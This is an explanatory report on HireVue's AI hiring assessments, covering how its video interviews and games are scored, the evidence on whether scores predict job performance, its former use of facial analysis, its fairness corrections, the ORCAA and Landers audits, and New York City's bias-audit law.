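# HireVue: AI hiring assessments, algorithmic audits and regulatory scrutiny

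## What does HireVue sell, and how does it score a candidate?

HireVue, a Utah company, sells interviewing software and hiring assessments to large employers. Its best-known product is the one-way video interview, in which a candidate records timed answers to preset questions with no interviewer present. Employers can add software that scores the answers, and most of the controversy around the company concerns this scoring.

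A candidate gets a link by email or text message and opens it on a computer, tablet or phone with a camera. The candidate typically answers four to six interview questions and plays two or three short games, which takes 15 to 25 minutes in all, according to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025). Before the scored part, a consent screen explains the use of AI. Candidates who refuse the use of AI record answers to the same questions, and a recruiter rates those answers by hand. The employer decides how much preparation time to allow, from none to unlimited, and whether candidates may re-record an answer.

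The employer then receives a report with a result for each trait measured and an overall result that compares the candidate with everyone else who took the assessment for that job. HireVue can also produce a separate feedback report for candidates. It recommends that employers turn this option on but doesn't require it, and its sample email offers the report only to candidates who ask. In its 2026 *AI Readiness Guide* for corporate buyers, however, HireVue says that every assessed candidate gets a feedback report, which seems inconsistent with letting employers turn it off.

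### From mailed cameras to automated scoring

HireVue was founded in 2004 and was still shipping cameras to interviewees in 2010, according to its *About* page. It introduced software that ranks interviewed candidates around 2015, according to *HireVue Announces Investment from New Majority Investor The Carlyle Group*, a 2019 article on the Utah technology news site Silicon Slopes.

The Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, bought a majority stake in HireVue in 2019. Carlyle (2019) announced on October 15 that the deal had closed and that the venture investors Granite Ventures, Sequoia and TCV had kept minority stakes, as had management. Nobody disclosed the price. Business Insider reported that Carlyle would control the board and that HireVue had raised over $90 million in venture capital. Carlyle still seems to own HireVue, since Mergr's *HireVue Overview*, an entry in a database of company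 deals, listed Carlyle and TCV as the private equity owners in late 2025.

Kevin Parker was chief executive at the time of the sale and through the years of heaviest criticism. HireVue replaced him with Anthony Reynolds in February 2022 (HireVue, 2022), and replaced Reynolds in January 2024 with Jeremy Friedman, a co-founder of the education software company Schoology (HireVue, 2024). Two other people matter more for the scoring. Zuloaga was chief data scientist in 2022 and Nathan Mondragon was chief industrial-organizational (IO) psychologist, according to *Hirevue's AI Explainability Statement, An HR industry first* (Zuloaga, 2022). IO psychology is the study of people at work, and its literature on hiring tests is a century old. Mike Hudy is now chief science officer.

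HireVue bought much of the rest of its range. It added games by buying MindX. It acquired AllyO, a recruiting chatbot aimed at industries that hire in bulk, such as restaurants and retail, on October 6, 2020, according to PrivSource's *HireVue Acquires Modern Hire*. Its largest addition was Modern Hire, which it bought in May 2023 for its Virtual Job Tryouts, online simulations of the work a job involves (HireVue, 2023). In the announcement, HireVue said the merged company had "over 1,150" customers, which is the sum of its own 700 and Modern Hire's 450. It still gave that figure three years later.

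HireVue's flagship customer is Unilever, the consumer goods group, which HireVue named in a 2019 investment release carried by Talent4Boards as *HireVue Announces Investment from The Carlyle Group as its Majority Investor*. HireVue's list of gains starts with a 90% cut in time-to-hire, a 131% return on investment and a 16% increase in the diversity of new hires, none of which measures how well anyone did the job. Further down the page, HireVue claims "13% more top performers" and 29% less turnover. These figures would bear on job performance, but HireVue gives no employer, baseline or comparison group for either.

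### From a recording to a score

To score a one-way interview, HireVue first turns the recorded speech into text with automatic speech recognition software from Rev.ai. HireVue reports that the software's average word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, is under 10% for English in the United States, compared with 15–25% for the rival systems HireVue tested and 5–10% for human transcribers. Rev.ai's rate ranged from 7% to 10% across White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. The later stages of scoring use only the text, so HireVue says that accent plays no part in the score, but an accent that the software transcribes badly can still change that text.

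Recordings with too little usable speech go to a human reviewer. About 5% of recordings did in 2020, according to *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), a report by ORCAA, a consultancy HireVue hired to examine one use of its software.

The next stage turns the transcript into numbers. HireVue took RoBERTa, an openly available language model from Facebook, and trained it further on interview transcripts (over 1.5 million, according to the HireVue guide). This produced 19 language models, one for each competency that the interviews can measure, such as adaptability, communication or willingness to learn. Each model converts an answer into 768 numbers that represent the answer's meaning in context. The models can therefore distinguish a "green" initiative from a green car, which a word count would not. HireVue argues that this also makes the test harder to game with keywords.

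A second model, a form of regression, converts the 768 numbers into a competency score, a number for how well the candidate showed that one trait. For its standard, or pre-built, assessments, HireVue fitted this model to predict human ratings. About 60 trained raters scored recorded answers on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert", with a description of typical behavior at each level. Two or three raters scored each answer, and HireVue discarded or re-scored answers on which they disagreed widely. The latest set holds 99,411 ratings. The psychologist Richard Landers, whose audit summary HireVue (2020) published, found that the raters' initial training took around 90 minutes, and that HireVue dropped any question for which no model could predict the average human rating well enough.

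So a pre-built competency score predicts how a trained rater would have rated the answer. The calculation doesn't use anyone's later job performance.

ORCAA says HireVue builds custom assessments around outcomes that the client picks, such as sales, length of stay or performance review scores, and that the model may predict job performance directly instead of scoring a general trait like adaptability. That is closer to what the employer cares about, but it makes the model only as good as the employer's records, and a performance review is one manager's opinion. Custom models were once a large part of the business. In February 2021, Parker told SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, that there were "thousands of customized models at different companies". HireVue's current documents mostly cover the 19 standard competencies, which customers can select and weight to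 suit a role.

People can't interpret the 768 numbers directly, so HireVue's staff explain a score by removing a sentence or phrase from the answer, running the model again and measuring how much the score changes. In the adaptability model, phrases such as "handle change very easily" and "deal with challenges" have large effects. Employers can also buy Interview Insights, which uses Claude, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, to write an explanation of each rating from the transcript. Claude did not produce the rating, so its explanation is plausible but doesn't show how the scoring model reached it.

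Older models also used facial analysis, which measures a face's movements to infer something about the person, unlike facial recognition, which identifies who the person is. The software registered movements such as a smile or a furrowed brow, Zuloaga told SHRM, and the model used them as inputs alongside the candidate's words. She said that they correlated with job performance in some customer-facing roles. *In re HireVue*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) about its complaint against the company, cites HireVue as saying that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. HireVue stopped building such features into new models in 2020 and removed them from existing ones as each came up for annual review. In early 2021, Zuloaga still described pauses and tone of voice as small factors, but the company now says that its interview scores use neither.

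HireVue scores its games by the same method, but with a different target, the result of a conventional test of mental ability. It had several hundred people play the games and take such tests, then fitted a regression that predicts the test result from the levels a player won and lost, the answers they chose and the highest level they reached. One game, Digitspan, is meant to measure working memory. The difficulty adapts as the candidate plays, and a set of games takes perhaps 6 to 15 minutes, compared with 30 to 45 for a conventional test. Another game, Portrait, asks people to choose between pairs of images and scores them on five broad personality traits. HireVue (2025) says that it scores its Virtual Job Tryouts without AI, using fixed formulas that psychologists wrote.

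### Tiers, rankings and who watches the video

Recruiters see a relative score. HireVue explains on a help page that an assessment score of 75% means the candidate scored above 75% of the interview population, so the same answers can get a higher or lower score depending on who else applied.

HireVue recommends that employers hide the numerical scores and show tiers instead. HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022) gives an example with a top tier from 67% to 100%, a middle tier from 36% to 66% and a low tier from 0 to 33%, and suggests an action for each. One suggested action below the top tier is for the recruiter to view the interview only "if volumes are insufficient". HireVue stresses that employers set every threshold and make every decision. That is formally true, but an employer with plenty of applicants could follow the example and reject people whose recordings no one had watched.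 In the use that ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and human reviewers looked only at those in between.

### How HireVue checks for group differences

Because a score can end an application, the pass rates of different groups matter legally. In American law, a rule that looks neutral has an adverse impact if one protected group passes at a substantially lower rate. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by that of the group with the highest pass rate. In ORCAA's example, 75% of men and 70% of women pass, so the ratio is 0.70 / 0.75, or 0.93. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. With 75% of men passing, the women's pass rate could fall to 60% before the ratio dropped below 0.8.

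The ratio also depends on where the employer sets the pass mark. The pass rates in HireVue's 2020 technical report, which Landers reviewed, assumed a cut at the 34th percentile, which lets about two thirds of candidates through. If an employer uses the same scores to advance only the top tenth, a small gap between groups can produce a much lower ratio.

HireVue tries to reduce these gaps before it releases a model, and its method has changed. In 2020 it relied largely on choosing which inputs the model used. Staff sampled the training data so that each group was well represented, then tested every input for correlation with race, gender and age. They left out inputs that correlated strongly with group membership and added little to the prediction, but could keep such an input if it predicted the outcome well.

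The current models build the correction into the fitting itself, with a technique that HireVue calls multipenalty optimization and that Rottman and colleagues described in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 2023. An ordinary regression looks for the weights that make the prediction error as small as possible. HireVue's version, in outline, minimizes a sum:

prediction error + *a* × (size of the weights) + *b* × (score gap between groups)

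The *a* term reduces overfitting to the training data. The *b* term penalizes reliance on inputs that separate the groups, so those inputs get smaller weights even where they would have improved the prediction. If *b* is zero, the model matches the human ratings as closely as it can, including any group differences in them. As *b* increases, the gap between groups shrinks and the scores match the ratings less closely. HireVue describes its scores as both close to expert judgment and free of the experts' unconscious biases, and the choice of *b* determines how much closeness to expert judgment it gives up to reduce those biases.

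After fitting a model, HireVue tests it for differences between groups before release. In the 2020 procedure, it measured the size of any difference, mainly with the impact ratio, and checked whether chance could explain it. It withheld a model that failed both checks. If the evidence was mixed or the sample too small, it could still release the model, with a recommendation that the employer not use it to disqualify anyone. HireVue can test only for groups it has data on, usually defined by gender, race or ethnicity, and age. Employers often collect no data on disability or religion. Monitoring after release also depends on whether the employer shares its applicants' demographic data.

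### Most customers buy only the video

In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024), a privacy suit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, a former HireVue senior vice president of product swore that the scoring software is an "optional add-on component" to the basic interview platform and that most customers do not use it. He said only one of the six plaintiffs had sat an interview with it. According to the court's opinion, the plaintiffs did not rebut his declaration, though HireVue had an obvious interest in making it. Someone who has "done a HireVue" may well have recorded a video that only recruiters assessed.

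HireVue (2026) counts 80 million video interviews and over 180 million assessments. These figures do not help determine the share scored by AI, because the assessment total does not separate AI-scored assessments from other kinds. That total is also lower than the "over 200 million" assessments in the company's statement a year earlier.

### The products of 2026

Two new products extend AI to the steps before and during the interview. One of them, Assessment Builder, launched in February 2026 and selects the tests for a job. Previously, a psychologist had to study the job to decide which competencies to measure. Now an employer can supply a job description and get a recommended assessment within minutes. One model estimates from the description how important each competency is, OpenAI's reasoning models match HireVue's test content to the role under human oversight, and a set of rules from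 HireVue's psychologists assembles the result. The product doesn't handle candidate data or score candidates. Employers can choose assessments with or without AI-scored parts, according to the launch text in HRTech Cube's *Hirevue Announced the Launch of Assessment Builder*.

AI Interviewer, which went on sale on June 18, holds a spoken two-way conversation with each applicant. It grew out of technology from Hireguide, a startup that HireVue bought in March (HireVue, 2026). HireVue says that the responses "can be scored" against validated rubrics to give recruiters a ranked list. Much less is public about this scoring than about the scoring of one-way interviews. According to the component list in HireVue's guide, OpenAI's language models generate the questions, carry on the conversation and write the summaries, while software from Speechace grades the applicant's English. The list does not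 make clear which component applies the rubrics.

Landers saw the identical questions and lack of follow-ups in the older one-way interview as a strength, because they make candidates' scores comparable. The newer conversation adapts to each applicant, which loses some of that comparability. The English grading also covers fluency and pronunciation, so how applicants speak counts again if their employer uses it.

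## Do HireVue's scores predict who will do a job well?

The published evidence indicates that HireVue's scores predict job performance, but weakly. HireVue has good evidence that its software scores answers much as a trained human rater would, but that doesn't establish that candidates with higher scores go on to do the job better. If the raters' own judgments had little to do with performance, a model could imitate them perfectly and still be useless to an employer. HireVue's evidence about job performance is thinner, and the best of it comes mostly from call centers.

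Most of this evidence takes the form of correlations, which here run from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

### How closely the software matches human raters

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, gives the fullest account. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue and the fifth at Utah State University. They built models for 15 competencies using recorded answers from real US job applicants, mostly for entry-level jobs. Thirty raters scored the answers. The researchers trained each model on nine tenths of the answers and had it predict the ratings of the remaining tenth, repeating this until every answer had been used for testing. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.66 on average, ranging from 0.55 for team orientation to 0.74 for compassion. HireVue now reports an average of 0.69.

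The software agreed with the panel about as well as a new panel of raters would have. The raters didn't fully agree among themselves, and the reliability of their averaged ratings was also 0.66, which means that a new panel would have matched the original at about that level.

The models are less good at telling competencies apart. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average, and communication scores correlated more strongly with the scores for other traits (0.74) than with human ratings of communication (0.66). Liff and colleagues attribute this partly to overlapping inputs and partly to their study design, in which raters judged communication from the same answers as the other traits. *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, a preprint, reports a similar result outside HireVue. A large language model scored 117 people's written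 answers for four competencies, and the scores were substantially intercorrelated. When a recruiter sees six separate trait scores, each probably reflects, in large part, how well the candidate answers interview questions in general.

Applicants' scores also change when they interview again. Among those who took a second interview, on average six weeks later, the two scores for a competency correlated at 0.72. HireVue calls its models "completely consistent", which is true only in the sense that the same transcript always gets the same score. In HireVue's own example, the top tier starts at the 67th percentile. If scores follow a bell curve, a candidate at the 84th percentile on one competency has about a one in three chance of scoring below that cutoff the next time.

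HireVue itself also raises the concern that its software might underrate exceptional candidates whose answers are unlike anyone else's. It replies that human raters might reject such people too, that an assessment has several questions and often includes games, and that recruiters can always watch the recording, though the recording helps only if a recruiter watches it.

### How well scores predict performance

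Liff and colleagues also compared scores with measures of job performance in five US organizations.

| Job | Outcome | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales, call center | Revenue relative to marketing spend | 228 | 0.27 |
| Customer service, sporting goods call center | Quality assurance score | 165 | 0.23 |
| Customer service, insurance call center | Customer satisfaction survey | 259 | 0.26 |
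| Maintenance, manufacturing | Supervisor's rating | 292 | 0.20 |
| Customer service, insurance call center | Supervisor's rating | 180 | 0.23 |

The weighted average correlation is 0.24. If an employer split its workers at the median score, and assuming bell curves again, about 58% of the high scorers would be above-average performers, compared with 42% of the low scorers. Both figures would be 50% if the scores were unrelated to performance. The difference could be useful to an employer that hires thousands of people a year, but it is a poor basis for confidence about any one candidate.

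The comparable figure for structured interviews scored by humans is 0.32, from a 2022 meta-analysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues that Liff and colleagues cite. That would give about 60% instead of 58%. So the software seems to do slightly worse than human interviewers but cost far less, which is roughly what Liff and colleagues conclude. On a help page, HireVue has told recruiters that the model is "better at predicting than human evaluators". The 2024 results don't support this claim, but they don't quite refute it either, because no humans rated the interviews in these five samples and the 0.32 comes from other people in other jobs.

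The 0.24 correlation may be too low, and it may not generalize to other jobs. Employers can only measure the performance of people they hired, and if they had already screened out low scorers, the remaining range of scores is narrower and the correlation shrinks. Liff and colleagues did not correct for this. Generalizing is difficult because four of the five samples come from call centers, where the work is mostly talking, and none includes managers or graduate professionals. The maintenance workers answered a single scored question, and their supervisors rated them on a three-point scale.

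HireVue's marketing uses higher numbers. *HireVue's Assessment Science*, a company white paper by Leutner, Liff and colleagues (2021), reports correlations of 0.25 to 0.49 across six industries. The lowest is for sales by hotel reservation agents, and the figure for technology sales representatives is 0.42. The highest is for flight attendants, by far the largest sample at 53,194 people, but it measures how well the model predicted whether the airline hired them, not how well they did the job. If the recruiters saw the scores before deciding, some of that correlation is circular. The retail figure is for predicting whether people stayed a year.

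The remaining results are more relevant, and a custom model built to predict one company's sales might well beat a general one. But such a model is fitted to the same outcome used to judge it, so it needs to be tested on people it wasn't trained on. The white paper's table doesn't make clear which figures come from such a test, so I would put more weight on the 0.24.

HireVue's evidence for its games is indirect. Results on its cognitive games correlate at 0.51 to 0.67 with a conventional test of mental ability, and the white paper relies on decades of research showing that conventional tests predict job performance. That argument is reasonable, though some predictive power is lost at each step. By 2021, HireVue had hosted 19 million video interviews, but its own scientists wrote that year that little research was available on whether games and video analytics suit this purpose (Leutner,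 Liff and Mondragon, 2021, *The potential of game- and video-based assessments for social attributes*).

### What outside researchers have found

Independent researchers have mostly built their own models and tested them on mock interviews. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, by Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, used three samples of mock interviews with a total of 1,073 participants. The models matched interviewers' ratings of personality about twice as well as they matched participants' descriptions of themselves. The average correlation with interviewers' ratings was still only 0.37, well below HireVue's 0.66 for competencies. The models' scores did predict college grades. *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, published by SIOP, the professional society for industrial-organizational psychologists, describes the result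 as "some validity evidence".

In *Are automated video interviews smart enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) studied how well automated video interviews assess cognitive ability. What people said predicted it best, and adding tone of voice or facial behavior did not improve the predictions. The researchers concluded that such assessments should score only words.

These studies support the idea that software can extract useful information from interview answers. They don't test HireVue's models, and students in a mock interview have less reason to polish their answers than people who need the job. The figures linking HireVue's scores to job performance still come from HireVue and its co-authors.

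### What the face added

Facial analysis became a public controversy on October 22, 2019, when Drew Harwell of the Washington Post published an investigation of HireVue. According to Brookings' *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default*, he reported that the company's software had assessed over a million video interviews. A complaint later filed in the privacy suit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois cites the Post as reporting that facial expressions could make up 29% of a candidate's score.

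Psychologists had strong reasons to doubt that facial analysis could predict job performance. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on faces and emotion published earlier that year by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people scowl in only about 30% of cases when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A scowl is therefore poor evidence of anger, and even poorer evidence of how someone will treat customers. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics, told SHRM that expressions vary with culture, context and disability, that candidates can fake them, and that nobody had independently validated facial analysis as a predictor of job success.

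By HireVue's own figures, nonverbal data added little to its models' predictions, even if, as the company could argue, the models only needed a statistical link between movements and an outcome and never had to identify an emotion. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports that, according to Zuloaga, nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

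The face could make up 29% of a score but add only 0.25% to its accuracy because facial and verbal information can overlap. Zuloaga said that people's words and faces usually "align closely", so a model can give weight to a smile that mostly duplicates what the answer already shows. Removing the smile would then barely change the model's accuracy. For most candidates the duplication was harmless. But for someone with facial paralysis, or from a culture where people smile less at strangers, face and words might not align, and the facial inputs could lower the score with almost no gain in accuracy to justify it.

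Accounts of when HireVue's visual analysis ended often confuse three dates. HireVue stopped putting visual analysis into new models in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. According to Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026), HireVue states in the notice for a 2026 settlement that it began phasing out the models at issue, which allegedly analyzed faces or voices, in 2020 and had retired them all by February 2023. But in March 2022, HireVue (2022) said publicly that its AI tools "do not assess any visual or audio aspects" of an interview. That statement is hard to reconcile with the 2023 date unless it covered only the newer models.

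HireVue's researchers also continued to use face images to check scores for group differences. Liff and colleagues lacked demographic data for the applicants in their training sample, so they used software to infer gender, race and age from video thumbnails. The inferences played no part in scoring. The inferences of race were correct 87% of the time in an earlier study, so errors add some noise to the fairness results.

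### The "snake oil" argument

In November 2019 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a talk at MIT called *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil*. He said AI was making real progress in perception, such as recognizing faces or transcribing speech, but he called predicting social outcomes, including job performance, fundamentally dubious. He described hiring tools that judge candidates by body language and speech patterns as elaborate random number generators. His main evidence was the Fragile Families Challenge, in which research teams used thousands of data points on each family to try to predict how the children's lives would go. The best machine learning models barely beat a simple formula with four variables.

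Zuloaga answered this criticism in 2021. She told SHRM that HireVue did not just watch how people talk and infer who they are, which "would be a horrible model if it were true". She said the models relied mostly on the content of the answers. Her 0.25% figure supports this, although some of the older models were still in use when she said it.

A correlation of 0.24 is well above chance, and it appeared in all five organizations, so the charge that HireVue's scores are like a random number generator's doesn't hold for scores based on language. The correlation also has an ordinary explanation, since people who can describe handling a difficult customer are somewhat more likely to be good at handling one. Employers have relied on the same logic in structured interviews for decades.

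The argument about prediction holds up better. A correlation of 0.24 means the scores account for about 6% of the variation in performance. Much of the rest depends on things no interview can reveal, such as the manager, the team and what happens in the employee's life. Narayanan's comparison with simple formulas also remains unanswered, because Liff and colleagues compare their scores with outcomes but not with a crude alternative such as the length of the answer. If word count alone had a correlation of 0.20, the 768 numbers from the language model would add very little.

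Hickok also objected to language scoring, arguing that software couldn't yet grasp nuance or context. HireVue's scoring still builds on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so the great improvement in language models since 2021 doesn't settle whether the objection still holds.

### When the transcript is wrong

Because the software scores only the transcript, a transcription error can change the score. HireVue has acknowledged on a help page that transcription can be less accurate when a candidate is hard to understand, and compared this to a misunderstanding in an ordinary interview. But a human interviewer can ask the candidate to repeat something.

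In the best-known study of unequal error rates, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft in 2020. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old, but Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major systems still make far more errors for Black speakers. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*, a legal filing against HireVue and one of its customers, Robin Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that several systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard of hearing people and got about half of their words wrong.

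HireVue's error rates for Rev.ai are far lower than Koenecke's and differ little by race. In *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, Sheard (2025) studied how Australian employers use hiring software. The Guardian reported from her study that one company's error rate was under 10% for US speakers but between 12% and 22% for non-native speakers, with the highest rate for people from China. The Guardian didn't name the company, but the other details it gave match HireVue. HireVue said in its 2025 statement that it had tested accents and that Rev.ai did better than its rivals, but it didn't give the rates.

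The average answer in Liff and colleagues' sample lasted about 105 seconds, or about 260 words at a typical speaking rate. An error rate of 10% means 26 wrong words, 22% means 57, and the rate Zhao found for deaf speakers means 130. These counts don't show how much a score would change, because losing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while losing "the" does no harm. A better test would score the same answers twice, once from a human transcript and once from the software's, and compare the differences by accent and disability.

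In 2021, Sheridan Wall and Hilke Schellmann tested two other vendors' products, MyInterview and Curious Thing, for MIT Technology Review. They answered English-language interviews by reading a Wikipedia article in German. MyInterview rated the candidate a 73% match for the job, and Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for English. HireVue's white paper lists an unexpected language among the problems that should stop the software from scoring an interview and send it to a human. Schellmann's later book on hiring software, *The Algorithm* (2024), also covers HireVue.

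### Candidates, coaching and AI-written answers

HireVue reports that, of 1.5 million candidates who gave feedback, 80% enjoyed the experience, 89% said it respected their time, and 70% rated it 9 or 10 out of 10. It doesn't give a response rate, and candidates who are waiting to hear about a job have a reason to give positive feedback. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, however, 66% of US adults said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Both results could be right, since the people who dislike the idea most may never apply.

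HireVue publishes example questions and the rating scale for communication, and it recommends that employers allow unlimited preparation time and retakes. This makes the interview less stressful and probably fairer to nervous people, but a score then partly reflects how much practice and advice someone had. Coaching could make scores more accurate by helping candidates remember a relevant example, but it would make them less accurate if it supplied a polished story.

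AI-written answers are a harder problem. In 2021 HireVue argued that open-ended questions limit cheating because there are no answer options to share. A chatbot can now write a good answer to one in seconds, and a candidate with unlimited preparation time can read it aloud. A person watching the video might notice that the candidate is reading, but the scoring model can't detect it because HireVue dropped facial and vocal inputs and the model now uses only the transcript.

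Liff and colleagues presented parts of their study at a conference in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so much of their data must come from applicants who wrote their own answers. If many applicants now read out answers written by a chatbot, the software's scores could still correlate with human ratings of the text at 0.66 while their correlation with job performance fell. HireVue would need performance data on recent hires to check whether this has happened.

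## What did the audits of HireVue test, and what did they leave out?

Three outside auditors have examined HireVue's scoring. In 2020, ORCAA studied the fairness of one use of the scoring, and Richard Landers reviewed the psychology behind it. DCI Consulting Group, a human resources consultancy, later calculated pass rates by sex and race to meet New York City's Local Law 144. Only DCI reported pass rates for real groups of applicants, and the scores look much fairer at a low pass mark than at a high one. None of the three gathered its own data on job performance or reported how people with disabilities score.

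### ORCAA's audit of one use case

ORCAA, whose founder Cathy O'Neil wrote the book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, conducted its audit in April and May 2020 and reported in December. It examined pre-built assessments for early-career jobs, including campus hiring. These assessments used interview answers and games to score eight competencies.

For much of the audit, ORCAA interviewed HireVue's teams, one client, an AI fairness researcher and organizations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. It placed these groups and their concerns on a grid, which it calls an ethical matrix, and used it to decide with HireVue which concerns mattered most. HireVue then listed the steps it would take on each. Of the 20 steps in the report, HireVue had completed or begun six before the audit and had since finished another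 four. The other ten were in progress or planned.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It identified score gaps between groups as a key risk and accepted that HireVue's testing addressed it. It also wrote that "every assessment" meets the main US fair-hiring standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age, which is a broad claim for an audit of one use case. The report includes no actual pass rates that readers could use to check this claim.

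The most concrete problem involved the roughly 5% of videos that HireVue referred to human reviewers for lack of content. The referral rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then began scoring them by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals. But a model trained on human ratings presumably gives "I don't know" a low score, so the gap may have moved to the scores. ORCAA gives no scores from before and after the change, so it is unclear whether candidates benefited. HireVue was also considering a follow-up question such as "Could you say more?", which seems more likely to help.

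In HireVue's historical data, some groups also appeared more likely to abandon an assessment partway through. This matters even if the scoring is fair, because people who drop out never get a score.

ORCAA acknowledges the limits of its work. It left out custom assessments, which may predict job performance directly. It checked validity only by testing whether the models reproduce the scores of trained human raters or psychometric tests. It relied on HireVue's word about which remedies were in place. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging use case, and it warned that the one chosen was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

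### The dispute over the press release

HireVue (2021) announced the audit on January 12, 2021, and called the assessment "a representative use case". ORCAA wrote, in a report on pre-built assessments, that "the assessments" work as advertised. In the announcement's main quotation, HireVue replaced "the" with its own name in square brackets, so the sentence seems to cover everything it sells. The announcement did mention that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates.

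In a Fast Company article, which Jonathan Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, the policy researcher Alex Engler argued that the audit had skipped the assessments that drew the most criticism, those that used facial analysis or predicted employee performance. He also argued that HireVue's partial quotation of the report suggested a clean result for all of its assessments. HireVue let him download the report only after he agreed not to share it, so he couldn't quote it to show this. Engler also wrote that ORCAA had proposed wider examinations of HireVue's algorithms, but the report as posted contains no such proposal.

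ORCAA did not look at the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* Zuloaga replied that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case to keep the discussion concrete. HireVue also argued that it had been transparent because anyone could download the report. O'Neil declined to comment to Fast Company and told The Markup that she could not comment, so the report is ORCAA's only public response in this dispute.

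If ORCAA did ask for a single use case, it would be unfair to blame HireVue for the narrow scope. HireVue's defense of the word "representative" is weaker. Zuloaga said the use case had "substantial overlap" with the assessments most candidates take, which may be true of the competencies involved. But a month after the release, Parker still put the number of custom models in the thousands, none of which the audit covered.

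### Landers's review of the psychology

Landers covered more of the science. In the summary that HireVue published, he reports spending 18 hours on meetings and reading, and he also took the assessments. HireVue supplied 983 pages of documents and suggested factual corrections to a draft. Landers spent about half of the 18 hours reading, so if he read everything in that time, he read over 100 pages an hour.

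He concluded that HireVue generally "reaches or exceeds industry standards" for high-stakes tests and found no weakness that critically undermined its approach. He particularly praised how HireVue's psychologists studied each job before choosing what to test. Employers that use Assessment Builder can now skip that study, so this praise may no longer apply to every customer.

The details are more mixed:

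- Agreement among HireVue's raters ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, compared with 0.84 in a 1994 meta-analysis of structured interviews, although Landers cautioned that the figures may not be comparable.
- HireVue had no reliability figures for its emotional intelligence games, and it had not checked one of them, Pulse, against any existing measure of impulse control.
- The emotional stability score from the game Portrait seemed to be largely a measure of extraversion.
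- Many validity figures for the games appeared to come from the same people HireVue had used to build the scoring, which tends to inflate such figures.

HireVue also cited 20 studies in which scores had an average correlation of 0.47 with outcomes such as job performance and turnover, about twice the 0.24 its researchers later published. Landers wrote that HireVue hadn't described these outcomes in enough depth.

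He found no significant adverse impact at the 34th-percentile pass mark, but he recommended repeating the test on each customer's own applicants. He also observed that HireVue offers people with disabilities accommodations or another form of assessment, and so avoids claiming that its scores are valid for them.

### What HireVue's own documents disclose

HireVue published AI ethical principles in 2019 and created an expert advisory board. Such principles state aims and give outsiders no figures to check. They also didn't settle whether HireVue should drop video analysis. Engler reports that the board's fairness expert, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, quit that year over the company's resistance to doing so.

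The AI explainability statement is far more useful because it explains the scoring method, the correction for group differences and the use of tiers, though it is still the company's own account.

Two groups of academics had already assessed vendors' claims from public documents in early 2020. Manish Raghavan and colleagues, in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined 18 vendors of hiring assessments. They pointed out that adjusting a test only to produce similar pass rates doesn't ensure that it is equally accurate for each group. If half of the men and half of the women pass, the impact ratio is a perfect 1, but the test could still pick out the best men while choosing among the women almost at random. The published audits of HireVue don't rule this out, because none of them reports accuracy separately for each group.

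Javier Sánchez-Monedero, Lina Dencik and Lilian Edwards asked whether such fixes would satisfy British law, using HireVue as one of three examples. UK equality law has no four-fifths threshold, so a smaller gap can count as indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify the practice. A model with an impact ratio of 0.85 could be acceptable under the American rule of thumb and still be unlawful in Britain.

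### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits some employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. Employers must publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates in advance. The notice must list the characteristics that the tool evaluates, and candidates can request a different selection process or an accommodation, as HireVue explains to customers in *What’s the NYC hiring law?* Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

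New York City's AI hiring law doesn't cover many uses of hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it applies only if the employer relies exclusively on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so one whose recruiters only consult HireVue's tiers could conclude that it needs no audit. When an employer posts nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law, a result that gives *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, its title.

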